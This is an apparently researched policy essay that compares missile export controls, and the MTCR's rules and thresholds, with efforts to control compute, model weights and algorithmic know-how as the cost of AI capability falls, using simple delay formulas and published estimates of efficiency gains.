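# Controlling the Spread of Frontier AI as Its Cost Falls: Evidence from Missile Export Controls

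## What supplier controls try to do, and the problem of falling cost

Export controls are laws that require firms to get their government's permission before selling certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. Governments have used them for decades to slow the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and of the missiles that could carry them. Since October 2022, the United States has also used them to keep China from getting the advanced chips used to train and run artificial intelligence.

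These controls restrict sellers, so a buyer whom one seller turns away can look for another, build the technology at home, or wait. A buyer loses little by waiting when the technology gets cheaper every year. A technology that only a superpower can afford in one decade may be affordable for a middling state in the next and for a militia in the one after. Missile guidance roughly followed this pattern. AI may too, because better methods keep reducing the computing power needed for a given level of ability. Partly for this reason, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a treaty that would restrict some AI research as well as chips.

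The cost of a fixed level of AI capability falls over time, but the cost of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given date, rises. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) estimates that staying at the frontier becomes 2 to 3.5 times as expensive every year. Last year's model can therefore become widely affordable even as the newest models become harder to afford.

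### Supplier regimes and export licences

If one country refuses a sale and its neighbour makes it instead, the refusal only changes who profits. Supplier regimes, in which the states that can make a technology agree to restrict its sale to others, are meant to deal with this. The first of the four main regimes, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, began after India's first nuclear test in 1974. The Australia Group, which covers chemical and biological weapons, dates from 1985, after a UN investigation traced chemical weapons in the Iran–Iraq War to Western materials and equipment. The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) followed in 1987, and the Wassenaar Arrangement, for conventional arms and related goods, in 1996. The MTCR is the smallest of the four, with 35 member states.

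The export control regimes are informal groups, not treaties. *The multilateral export control regimes* (Brockmann and Héau, 2024) describes their rules as politically but not legally binding. Members agree by consensus on guidelines and a list of controlled items, tell one another which licences they have refused, and apply the rules through their own national laws. Consensus makes the lists slow to change. Mark Bromley and Giovanna Maletta of SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, wrote in 2026 that Russia, a member of every regime except the Australia Group, had been vetoing new entries. States that had discussed controls on quantum computers and semiconductors at Wassenaar went ahead and adopted them in national and EU law.

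A state carries out its side of the bargain through export licences, which are official permissions to export particular items. The UK Government's *United Kingdom Strategic Export Controls Annual Report 2025* (2026) sets out the British system. A company that wants to sell precision gyroscopes to a foreign distributor, for example, submits technical specifications, names the user and states what the user intends to do with the gyroscopes. Government specialists compare the specifications with the control lists, many of which come from the regimes. The Foreign Office then considers, among other things, whether the gyroscopes might reach an undesirable user, and the Ministry of Defence considers whether an enemy could use them against British or allied forces. The trade department decides, and the company can appeal against a refusal.

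Dual-use items are goods, programs or techniques with both civilian and military uses. A gyroscope, for example, steadies a missile as readily as a survey aircraft. Dual-use items also include bearings and aluminium alloys, and they are so numerous that no list could cover every part a weapons programme might use. British law therefore adds a catch-all rule, under which an unlisted item still needs a licence if there is concern that it will serve a programme for weapons of mass destruction or a military user in an embargoed country.

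In 2025 British officials issued 10,414 standard export licences. They refused 508 standard applications of all types, or 3.6 per cent of those they finalised. That low rate is poor evidence of how many exports the system prevents, since a firm that expects a refusal may never apply. The grounds for refusal are more informative. Officials cited the risk of diversion, in which a lawfully exported item is passed to a forbidden user, 437 times, and the catch-all rule for military end use 194 times (one refusal can rest on several grounds). Much of their work therefore consists of guessing where a shipment that looks harmless will go next.

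Export licensing covers knowledge as well as goods. Under the American "deemed export" rule, a US company that shares controlled technology with a foreign person inside the United States, even in conversation, needs a licence just as if it had shipped the technology abroad.

### Preventing, delaying, degrading, staying ahead

Officials give different accounts of what a control is for, sometimes within one speech. If a state wants a missile that can hit an air base 500 kilometres away, its potential suppliers may want to prevent it from ever getting one. They may settle for delay, so that it gets the missile in 2005 rather than 1995. They may accept limiting the missile's quality, so that it lands two kilometres from the runway rather than the fifty metres the state wanted. Or they may mainly want to keep a lead, with their own missiles and defences well ahead of whatever the state builds.

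Prevention and delay have different standards of failure. A control that delays a successful test flight by ten years, to 2005, has failed at prevention but succeeded at delay. Critics and defenders of a control often argue about different questions, because critics are judging whether it prevented a capability and defenders are judging whether it delayed one.

American missile policy began with a modest aim. The White House's *Nuclear Capable Missile Technology Transfer Policy* (1982), a directive that President Reagan signed five years before the MTCR, committed the United States "to hinder the proliferation" of nuclear-capable missiles. It directed officials to weigh how time-dependent an item's value was to the foreign programme and whether the buyer could get the item or an adequate substitute elsewhere, both of which bear on how long a refusal would delay the programme. But it also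 used the language of prevention, directing agencies to prohibit any export that would contribute to a foreign strategic missile programme.

The arms-control analysts Alberque and Wright (2021) argued in *Revitalizing the Missile Technology Control Regime* that the regime can delay and complicate a missile programme and raise its political and economic cost, but that a state willing to bear that cost will probably succeed. Stopping or reversing a programme requires additional security, diplomatic or economic pressure.

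Supplier controls also aim to limit the quality of the weapons a country can get, and this aim gets the least attention. The White House's *Strengthening U.S. Efforts to Limit Global Missile Proliferation* (1988) described the missiles then on the export market as relatively inaccurate and predicted that technical advances would make them more accurate and more lethal. More recently, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told a technology summit in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022) that restrictions after the invasion of Ukraine had forced Russia to use dishwasher chips in military equipment. He was defending his own government's policy, but his claim clearly illustrates the aim, because it describes Russia as still getting weapons, though of lower quality.

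In the better-known part of the same speech, Sullivan said the United States had previously used a "sliding scale", trying to stay a couple of generations ahead of its competitors. For technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips, he now said "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible". The new chip rules followed within a month. CNAS's *The Illusion of Controls* (2023), a commentary from a Washington think tank, contrasts the goal of the largest possible lead with the older test, under which officials blocked a sale if the item was for military use or if the transfer would impair the American advantage.

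That change fits poorly with the regimes. Bromley and Maletta point out that export controls have traditionally applied to all recipients, whereas sanctions single out one state to change its behaviour. A control meant to keep one rival behind closely resembles a sanction. It also has a Cold War precedent in COCOM, the committee through which Western states restricted sales to the Soviet bloc. COCOM's successor, Wassenaar, dropped the practice of targeting a named group of adversaries.

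Because a lead is relative, a control can succeed even if the target improves every year, provided that the leader improves as fast. But a lead offers limited protection against a danger that begins at a fixed level of capability. A model that can help an amateur make a pathogen remains dangerous even if someone else has a better model, unless the better model is useful for defence.

### What there is to control in AI

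A government that wants to slow the spread of frontier AI can try to control three things: compute, model weights and algorithmic know-how. Compute is the processing power that trains or runs a model. Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model. Algorithmic know-how covers the methods, data recipes and practical skill that determine how much capability a given amount of compute yields.

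| | Is it physical? | Can others copy it? | How many suppliers? | Does use exhaust it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Yes: chips in data centres | Only by building a chip industry | One to three firms at many steps of production | A chip is unavailable to others while it is busy |
| Model weights | No: a file | Yes, almost for free | A few developers, until somebody publishes or steals the file | No |
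| Algorithmic know-how | No: papers, code, people's heads | Written methods easily, practical skill more slowly | Tens of organisations at the frontier, and a wider open research community | No |

Compute is the most promising of the three. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, rated the inputs and outputs of AI training on how easily an outsider can detect them, restrict access to them and measure them, and on how concentrated their supply is. Only compute scored high on all four. The Taiwanese company TSMC made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips. It depended on lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML built, and Nvidia designed over 90 per cent of data-centre graphics processors. Each of these firms is a chokepoint because it supplies something that few companies make and that is hard to replace. Belfield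 (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, compares this with the nuclear regime, where each dual-use good has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide.

Unlike a rocket motor, a chip can be used from another continent. A Chinese firm can rent time on American chips in a third country without importing them. In November 2026 BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that licenses American dual-use exports, issued a rule restricting this. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in arms-embargoed countries, including China.

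The supply of model weights is highly concentrated at first, since a new frontier model exists only on its developer's servers. Sastry and colleagues gave trained models a high score for concentration but a low one for detectability. A single leak, theft or deliberate release ends the concentration for good, because nobody can recall a file from every disk that holds it. Some developers choose to release open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download. Anyone with a copy still needs hardware to run it, so compute controls keep some of their force after weight controls have failed. But running one copy takes far less hardware than training the model did.

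Know-how is the hardest thing for suppliers to control. Sastry and colleagues scored algorithms low on both detectability and excludability, and noted that the US government tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s. Non-proliferation in AI has usually meant controlling chips, but *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) extends the idea to algorithmic secrets and valuable training data. According to that paper, if the leading laboratories neither published nor leaked their methods, outsiders would have only what the open-source community knows, which is perhaps several months behind the frontier. That delay would be a modest gain, and it would depend on researchers not sharing the methods when they change jobs.

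### Later, dearer, worse: compared with what?

Evidence can help answer whether supplier controls work only if the question is more specific: compared with a world without the control, how much later did the targets get the capability, how much more did it cost them, and how much worse was it? Prevention is the extreme case in which the delay never ends. The added cost is easiest to express as a cost penalty, the factor by which a control multiplies the target's cost of getting the capability. Judging a control's effect on a lead also requires asking how it affected the leader.

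A control's effect is hard to measure because we cannot observe what would have happened without it. Alberque and Wright report that three states had cruise missiles in 1987, and that 23 states and one non-state group had them in 2021. These counts do not show whether the regime limited the spread, because they would be the same whether it had done nothing or had kept another twenty states from acquiring the missiles.

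A forecast from the time gives at least a rough baseline. The White House directive of 1988 predicted that by the late 1990s as many as 15 Third World countries would have produced missiles or be able to, and one can compare the actual number with that. The forecast is clearly flawed, because it came from officials who were arguing for stronger controls and "able to produce" is loosely defined. It was also made more than a year after the regime began, so it does not describe a world without one. However, nobody could adjust it afterwards to fit the outcome. Other possible baselines are a programme's own schedule from before the control and the progress of a similar programme that the control never affected.

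### Why missiles, and where the comparison breaks down

Missiles and AI share the features that make control difficult. Much of what goes into missiles is dual-use, and the 1982 directive warned that a state could develop a nuclear-capable missile through "an ostensibly civil space launch vehicle program". Important components, especially guidance, later became cheap. There were few suppliers at first. In 1988 the White House listed eleven potential sellers of complete missiles: the seven founders of the MTCR, the Soviet Union, China, North Korea and Israel. It expected Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, India and Iraq to join them within a decade, and noted that some of these countries were already passing production technology to others. AI raises a similar worry, because a state that cannot buy from the leader may soon be able to buy from the runner-up.

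Missiles are a better precedent for frontier AI than encryption is, because both missiles and frontier AI require hard-to-make hardware as well as knowledge. Woodward and Rogoyski recount how the United States classed strong encryption as a munition and had largely given up controlling it by 2000, after the knowledge had spread through publications and open-source code. AI weights and algorithms are software too, and may well spread the same way. But frontier AI also needs a scarce machine that only two or three companies in the world can make, which encryption never did. Long-range missiles had a similar hardware barrier, since their builders had to master solid propellants, small turbofan engines and heat-resistant materials as well as the theory.

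Missile controls are a poor guide to AI in other respects. A state that steals a missile design must still manufacture every missile it fires, but a thief who copies a model's weights has the finished product. AI also lacks a fixed threshold of concern. A missile that carries a nuclear warhead 300 kilometres is as dangerous today as it was in 1987, while the level of capability that counts as "frontier" changes every few months.

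Frontier models also differ from missiles in who owns and uses them. Long-range missiles were made for governments, so a ban on exporting them inconvenienced few ordinary customers. Frontier models belong to private companies that sell to the public worldwide. Woodward and Rogoyski stress that these companies answer to shareholders and creditors as well as to their home government. In June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to its two most advanced models. The company could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everybody.

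Costs also fall much faster in AI than they did for missiles, and export control institutions were built for the slower pace. The MTCR took five years to extend its scope from missiles for nuclear weapons to include those for chemical and biological weapons. By Belfield's figures, the compute used to train OpenAI's leading model grew ten-thousandfold in the four years between GPT-2 and GPT-4.

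## How falling cost erodes a control

When an export control raises the price of a capability whose cost is already falling, a buyer can wait until the price drops back to its level before the control. The length of the wait depends mainly on how fast the cost falls.

### The access effect and the performance effect

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) gives a simple model of the falling cost of AI training. It is based on compute efficiency, which relates the money an actor spends on training compute to the performance of the resulting AI model. An investment i buys b = fₕ(i) arithmetic operations, where fₕ is the price-performance of the hardware. Those operations yield an AI model with performance p = fₐ(b), where fₐ is algorithmic efficiency, so p = fₐ(fₕ(i)). Better chips improve fₕ and better methods improve fₐ, so the same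 money buys a better AI model each year.

The cost of training a model to a given level of performance can fall sharply. Training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled pictures, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, which is a fall by a factor of roughly 3.8 a year. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic said it could match GPT-3's performance for a tenth of the price, a fall by a factor of roughly 3.2 a year.

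Cheaper training has two effects. The access effect is that more actors can afford a given level of performance. The performance effect is that any given budget, including the largest, buys more performance. Pilz and colleagues illustrate both with a large investor, a mid-sized company and an individual. At first, none of them can train a model with "Capability X". As efficiency improves, the large investor gets there first, then the company, and finally the individual. By then, the large investor has a much better model.

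Capabilities can spread widely while the same few developers stay in front. Those developers will usually be the first to encounter a dangerous capability, and they may be able to use their lead to prepare defences before others catch up. But their advantage shrinks if performance has a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99 per cent accuracy in the early 2000s, and a bigger budget would now barely improve their accuracy. In direct competition, such as algorithmic trading, even a tiny advantage can remain valuable, though.

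### A formula for the delay

Simple algebra can illustrate the effect of adding a control, though it assumes that costs fall at a steady rate and that budgets stay fixed.

Suppose a capability costs C₀ today and its cost falls by a factor r each year. After t years it costs C₀/rᵗ. An actor with budget B can afford it once C₀/rᵗ = B, which happens after

T = ln(C₀/B) / ln r years.

Now suppose a control multiplies the actor's cost by k, the cost penalty. The actor has to wait until kC₀/rᵗ = B, so the control adds

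ln k / ln r years.

If a model costs $100 million to train and that cost falls threefold each year, then without a control, an actor with $1 million can afford it after 4.2 years. A control that makes everything ten times more expensive adds 2.1 years. If the cost fell by a factor of only 1.1 each year (r = 1.1), the same control would add about 24 years.

The added delay doesn't depend on C₀ or B. A hobbyist with $10,000 would wait 8.4 years without the control and 10.5 with it, the same delay of 2.1 years as for the actor with $1 million. Increasing the penalty also has strongly diminishing returns. Raising it from tenfold to a hundredfold only doubles the delay, to 4.2 years, and a hundredfold penalty is presumably far more than twice as hard to enforce.

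The lead looks different when measured in effective compute, which is the number of operations an actor can afford multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms. Suppose the leader and the rival have equal budgets and the rival faces a tenfold penalty. If the leader has 1,000 units of effective compute this year, the rival has 100. A year later, with r = 3, they have 3,000 and 300. The rival stays ten times behind however fast costs fall, but it reaches the leader's current level in 2.1 years if r = 3 and in 24 years if r = 1.1.

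Two officials could therefore disagree about whether the same control still works. A tenfold disadvantage matters about as much as ever to an official who cares how many copies of a model each side can run. But an official who fears a particular capability cares when the rival gets it, and that date moves closer as r rises.

### Growing budgets, decaying penalties and inputs that money cannot buy

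Rivals rarely keep their budgets fixed. If a rival's budget grows by a factor g each year, the control delays it by only ln k / ln(rg) years. In the example above, a tenfold penalty would delay a rival that doubled its spending every year by 1.3 years instead of 2.1.

The penalty may also shrink, as smugglers find routes and domestic firms learn to make substitutes. Only the penalty that remains when an actor could otherwise afford the capability delays it further, so a shrinking penalty mostly delays actors who were already close to affording it. Suppose a tenfold penalty falls by a third every year. After four years it is about twofold, and the actor with $1 million is delayed by only 0.4 years. An actor with $100,000 is not delayed at all, because it could not have afforded the model for 6.3 years even without the control, and by then the penalty has gone.

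Some controls cap the quantity of an input, so more money does not help. If a state cannot get more chips, it gains nothing when chips become cheaper elsewhere, and only better algorithms bring the capability closer. Suppose the capability needs a hundred times more operations than the state's chips can perform in a reasonable training run. If algorithms become 2.7 times more efficient each year, one of the estimates below, the state must wait more than four and a half years, whatever its budget.

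In the extreme case, a state can neither buy an input nor do without it. Every nuclear weapon, for example, needs fissile material, however good its design. For such an input, k is infinite, the formula gives no date, and the delay lasts until the state makes the material itself or steals it. Chips are a weaker barrier because better algorithms can partly replace them.

### How fast the cost of AI is falling

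#### Hardware

Hardware is the easiest part to measure, because chips have published specifications and roughly known prices. *Chip performance per dollar*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, covers 24 kinds of chip sold between 2023 and 2025, weighted by what buyers spent on each. After inflation, a dollar bought about 49 per cent more computing each year (90 per cent confidence interval, 36 to 66 per cent). Performance per dollar rose only 6 per cent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. These figures use each chip's theoretical peak speed, which real workloads may not reach.

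The rate is similar over a longer period. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) fits an exponential trend to Nvidia's data-centre chips from 2007 to 2025. Performance per dollar at 16-bit precision, a common number format in AI, rose by 40.8 per cent a year. The rate depends somewhat on the number format. *To Store or To Regenerate?* (2026) finds that the cost of 16-bit computing falls by 30 per cent a year, so a dollar buys 1.43 times as much computing each year. If each chip is priced at the lowest precision it supports, the cost falls by 41 per cent a year and the factor is 1.7.

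#### Algorithms

Algorithmic progress seems to be faster, but it is much harder to measure because researchers have to infer it by comparing models that reach the same performance with different amounts of compute. Anson Ho and colleagues did this in 2024 for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that they found the compute needed for a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. At that rate, the compute needed falls by a factor of 2.7 a year, with a range of 1.8 to 6.3 across the interval.

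Their estimate covers pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. It misses gains from later training, so the full rate is probably higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) instead estimates progress from benchmark scores, and *From AGI to ASI* (2026) gives its result as about sixfold a year. As a check, the *Rosetta Stone* paper also looked for later models that matched earlier ones with less compute. These comparisons gave factors from 2 to 400, with a median of about 10, but the paper describes the method as quite unreliable.

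The highest figure comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation. It estimates how quickly the training compute needed to match an existing capability falls, which is the rate that matters to a follower. The median across capability levels was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average, using weights the author chose by judgement, was about 60-fold. The author expected a fall of about 20-fold in the coming year, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 200.

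These intervals are too wide to rely on any single number. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, relaxing some of the statistical assumptions could change some estimates by close to a factor of ten, and much of the gain may come from better training data, which would make "algorithmic progress" partly a misnomer.

A rival may also progress more slowly than average, partly because many improvements help large training runs far more than small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares an estimated 22,000-fold gain over a decade, or 2.7-fold a year, with the gain for a very small run of 10¹⁶ operations. The small run may have gained only 20-fold, or 1.35-fold a year, which is less than the 32-fold that Moore's law would give from hardware over the same decade.

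Secrecy can also make a control on compute last longer. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) separates progress that all developers share from advantages that only some have. Over the period the paper covers, shared progress raised efficiency 7.5-fold, while developers differed by up to 61-fold in the compute they needed for the same capability. If a rival cannot learn the best developers' methods, its r is lower and a penalty on its compute lasts longer, so controls on chips and on know-how would reinforce each other.

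#### Running a model

Many actors don't need to train a model because they can run someone else's. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) used prices from April 2024 to November 2025 to calculate what each model cost to run on tests of science, mathematics and programming, then used regressions to estimate how the price of achieving a given score changed. For the best-value models, that price fell by a factor of five to ten a year, though the programming estimate is based on only 21 data points. They estimated that algorithmic progress alone lowered the price about threefold a year, by looking at open-weight models, where competition keeps profit margins low, and dividing out the fall in hardware prices.

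Other estimates of how fast running costs fall are much higher. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites earlier work that found declines of 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the score. Gundlach and colleagues think the difference arises partly because the earlier work used prices per token, the small chunk of text by which developers charge. Newer models often reason at length before answering, so a lower price per token does not always mean a lower price per answer. Their own results also varied with the level of capability. On the science test, the price of the highest scores fell 31-fold a year, while the price of the lowest fell only 1.7-fold. A control on a recent capability may therefore erode faster than one would expect from the average.

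#### What these rates do to a penalty

The table shows how long a tenfold penalty would last if the cost of a capability fell at each of these rates.

| What gets cheaper | Estimate from | Factor per year | Delay from a tenfold penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing per dollar, Nvidia chips, 2007–2025 | Del Sozzo and colleagues | 1.41 | 6.7 years |
| Computing per dollar, all major chips, 2023–2025 | Epoch AI | 1.49 (1.36–1.66) | 5.8 years (4.5–7.5) |
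| Pretraining compute for a fixed performance | Ho and colleagues | 2.7 (1.8–6.3) | 2.3 years (1.2–4.0) |
| Training compute for a fixed benchmark capability | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | About 6 | 1.3 years |
| Training compute to match an existing capability | MIRI | About 20 (2–200) | 0.8 years (0.4–3.3) |
| Running a model at a fixed score | Gundlach and colleagues | 5–10 | 1.0–1.4 years |

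Hardware and algorithmic gains multiply together, so the cost of training a given model falls faster than either row alone implies. Combining Epoch AI's hardware rate with the 2.7-fold pretraining rate gives r = 4, at which a tenfold penalty lasts 1.7 years. The worked example used r = 3, so if anything it overstated how long the penalty lasts.

Actual penalties may be smaller than tenfold. Del Sozzo and colleagues compared the B300, the most powerful Nvidia chip on the American market, with the best chips Nvidia could export under different versions of the American rules. The B300 offered 5.16 times as much processing power per dollar as the H20, the best exportable chip under the rules of January 2025. The ratio fell to 2.57 after Washington agreed in December 2025 to let approved customers buy the H200. With r = 4, those penalties amount to delays of about fourteen and eight months. Both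 figures assume that the buyer can get as many of the permitted chips as it can pay for, and they leave out Chinese chips and smuggling.

Falling cost also weakens rules that apply only above a fixed amount of training compute. *The Closing Window* (2026) points out that governments would have to keep lowering such thresholds as dangerous models became cheaper to train. Eventually training could move to small clusters that nobody monitors. If a single consumer graphics card were enough to train a dangerous model, controlling compute would probably be infeasible.

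### Do diminishing returns close the gap?

The formula treats being ten times behind in effective compute as equally serious at every level of capability. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that it becomes less serious over time. Their "meek" models are ones trained on a small, fixed budget, and their argument starts from a scaling law, an empirical formula relating compute C to loss L, which measures how badly a model predicts text:

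L = 1070 C^(−0.155) + 1.7.

No amount of compute reduces the loss below 1.7, and each further reduction needs a larger multiple of compute than the last. In one example, a meek developer spends $1,000 on training every year, while the leader starts at $1,000 and increases its spending 3.57-fold each year. Both benefit from hardware that improves 1.4-fold a year and algorithms that improve 2.8-fold. The leader pulls ahead at first, but both are approaching the same floor. With these values, the gap in loss peaks after a little over three years and then shrinks, even though the gap in spending keeps growing. With an older scaling law, the gap in loss peaks after about ten years.

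Under the same law, a rival with a tenth of the leader's effective compute always has a loss 43 per cent further above the floor than the leader's. As both losses fall, the absolute difference between them shrinks, by about 16 per cent a year if budgets are constant and r = 3.

The evidence for convergence is mixed. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson compared the best models overall with the best ones priced between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens, and found that the gap in scores on a general knowledge test had narrowed sharply. When they instead grouped models by size, a rough proxy for training compute, the gap seemed to stay constant or even grow. They also doubt that their argument covers models that learn from their own synthetic data or by trial and error, since such models are no longer just approaching the limits of human text.

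Loss is also an odd thing for a government to care about. In a follow-up, *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) show that whether the gap between the leader and a fixed-budget developer closes depends on how one measures capability. If the measure has an upper limit, as a test score does, the gap must eventually close. If it has no limit, the gap generally persists unless the measure grows extremely slowly with compute (C), more slowly than log log C.

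The same ability can often be measured on a scale with an upper limit or on one without. The share of one-hour programming tasks that a model completes cannot exceed 100 per cent, so cheap models will catch up on it. The length of the longest task a model can usually complete has no obvious limit, so the biggest spenders can stay ahead on that measure. In chess, for example, any cheap smartphone can now beat the world champion, but stronger engines still beat weaker ones.

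For export controls, whether a danger begins at a fixed threshold matters more than the general claim that those with less compute catch up. Fogelson and colleagues conclude that compute controls only delay dangers that do, such as an AI's ability to guide a novice through making a biological weapon. A control can preserve a lasting advantage where more capability is always useful, as it may be in a contest between attackers and defenders of computer networks. The gap can also widen for years before it closes, so the theorem is of little use in planning for the next few years.

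### Cheaper training and higher spending

An essay from Epoch AI argued that the leaders will spend more as training gets cheaper. Many commentators predicted the opposite in early 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek matched comparable models with about a tenth of the training compute. According to the essay, better algorithms make a large training run more rewarding, which is the performance effect again. They also make AI services cheap enough for customers to use in place of other things, including human labour. If AI substitutes easily enough for those other things, a fall in its price raises total spending on it.

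Spending has risen. According to the essay, investment in AI compute grew more than a thousandfold over the deep-learning era, while algorithms improved rapidly. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that the cost of frontier training grows 3.5-fold a year. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026). The most capable models are also getting more expensive to use. *The Price of Progress* finds that the cost of running them on benchmarks rises 3- to 18-fold a year, even as the price of reaching any fixed score falls.

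This doesn't prove that efficiency caused the spending, since investors might have put money into AI anyway. It also doesn't refute the meek-models argument, in which the gap in loss closes even under the assumption that the leader's budget grows 3.57-fold a year. Rising budgets do make the gap larger before it closes, and they keep the leaders ahead on measures that have no limit.

The growth in spending may not last. Spending on computers rose to about 1 per cent of American GDP by 2000 and then declined as a share, and the Epoch AI essay acknowledges that AI spending could do the same if AI cannot replace labour on a large scale. *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (2026) suggests that developers may already be overspending, because under most of its assumptions training compute is growing faster than would maximise profit. If leading developers' budgets stopped growing, a rival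 with a fixed budget would no longer fall further behind in effective compute each year, but a control would still multiply the rival's costs by k.

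## What the Missile Technology Control Regime restricts

For missiles, the cost penalty comes from the Missile Technology Control Regime, which consists of a few pages of export guidelines and a long technical list called the Annex. The United States began negotiating the regime in 1982 with the other members of the Group of Seven: Canada, France, West Germany, Italy, Japan and the United Kingdom. The seven agreed on the main terms by 1985 and announced the regime on 16 April 1987. Tom Karako of CSIS, a Washington think tank, writes in *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR* (2025) that the announcement was quiet partly because some members were half-hearted and may have been tempted to sell more missiles.

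Each of the seven would give up some sales on the understanding that the others would not make those sales instead. Under the "no undercut" policy, a government is expected to consult any member that has refused an export before selling a similar item. The seven restricted exports to one another much less than exports to other countries. For example, the United States continued to supply Polaris and Trident missiles to Britain, and European states kept building rockets together.

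### The two categories

Category I covers complete rockets and unmanned aircraft that can carry at least 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres, along with their major parts, such as rocket stages, re-entry vehicles and guidance sets. It includes systems that aren't weapons, such as space launchers, large research rockets and reconnaissance drones. Manned aircraft are not covered, although many can carry a nuclear bomb.

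The MTCR's guidelines call for "a strong presumption to deny" Category I exports, whatever their purpose. A government may approve one only on "rare occasions". It must first get a binding promise from the buyer's government to use the item only as stated, and not to modify it, copy it or pass it on without consent. The exporting government is also responsible for making sure the buyer keeps to the stated use.

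The rules for factories are even stricter. Members will not authorise any export of production facilities for Category I systems "until further notice". A state that buys a missile factory, rather than a fixed number of missiles, can become a supplier.

Category II is a longer list of items such as propellants, smaller engines, navigation equipment and test equipment, most of which have other uses. Governments review these exports case by case, considering factors such as the buyer's missile and space programmes and the risk that terrorists will get the item. Since 2003 the guidelines have also included a catch-all rule for unlisted items.

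A state outside the regime therefore has trouble buying a missile or a missile factory from a member, and has to build a missile from parts bought under separate licences. The added cost is largest for parts that only members make.

### Why 500 kilograms and 300 kilometres

Richard Speier, one of the American negotiators, explained where the numbers came from in an account that Karako reproduces. A Pentagon working group met on 3 June 1983 to define a "nuclear-capable" missile. A staff member at Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, had estimated that the lightest nuclear payload the states of concern were likely to develop in the medium term would weigh between 450 and 1,000 kilograms. The group chose the range using a map of Korea, the most compact region to which such missiles seemed likely to spread. An army there would want to keep its launchers well back from the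 border and hit targets well beyond it, which required a range of about 300 kilometres.

The group also suggested an accuracy of 10 kilometres, since missing by less than that would not much reduce the damage a 20-kiloton bomb did to a sprawling city. The final threshold uses only payload and range, not accuracy, which largely determines the value of a missile with a conventional warhead.

Alberque and Wright instead trace the range to the performance of the Soviet Scud missile. Speier's account is probably more reliable, because it is more detailed and comes from someone who was involved. The threshold did cover the Scud, which Karako says was the only widely sold ballistic missile above it in 1987.

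### Trading payload for range

A missile flies farther with a lighter warhead, so it has no single range. Take an invented one-stage missile that weighs 1,000 kilograms empty, carries 2,100 kilograms of propellant and expels its exhaust at 2,000 metres per second. With a payload of m kilograms, its speed when the propellant runs out is

v = 2,000 × ln((3,100 + m) / (1,000 + m)).

If we ignore air resistance, gravity during the burn and the curve of the Earth, a missile's greatest range is v²/g, where v is its speed at the end of the burn and g is 9.81 metres per second squared.

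| Payload | Range |
|---|---|
| 800 kg | 244 km |
| 500 kg | 313 km |
| 250 kg | 396 km |

A missile that can carry a 500-kilogram payload more than 300 kilometres belongs in Category I, even if its manufacturer truthfully advertises a range that sounds too short (800 kilograms for 240 kilometres) or a payload that sounds too light (250 kilograms for 390 kilometres). The Annex, in a copy published by the South African government, commits governments to "take account of the ability to trade off range and payload". Officials therefore have to work out what a design could do, and *Other Rocket and UAV Systems*, a chapter of a handbook on the Annex, warns that this may differ significantly from the manufacturer's specifications.

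The trade-off rule doesn't help if warheads get lighter than the 500-kilogram threshold. With 1,900 kilograms of propellant instead of 2,100, the same missile can carry 500 kilograms only 273 kilometres, so it stays out of Category I. But it can carry 300 kilograms for 331 kilometres. A state that learned to build a 300-kilogram nuclear warhead would have the weapon the working group wanted to keep from it, without needing a Category I missile.

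### The extension to chemical and biological weapons

Chemical and biological weapons were the first to expose this weakness, because they have no minimum weight comparable to a nuclear bomb's. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors found that Iraq had designed chemical and biological warheads for several kinds of missile. *The Missile Technology Control Regime and Shifting Proliferation Challenges* (Spector, 2018) describes three changes that the regime's members made in 1992 and 1993. They widened its purpose from nuclear weapons to all weapons of mass destruction. They added Item 19 to Category II to cover complete missiles with a range of at least 300 kilometres, however small the payload. They also extended the presumption of denial to any missile or Annex item that the exporting government judges to be intended for delivering such weapons.

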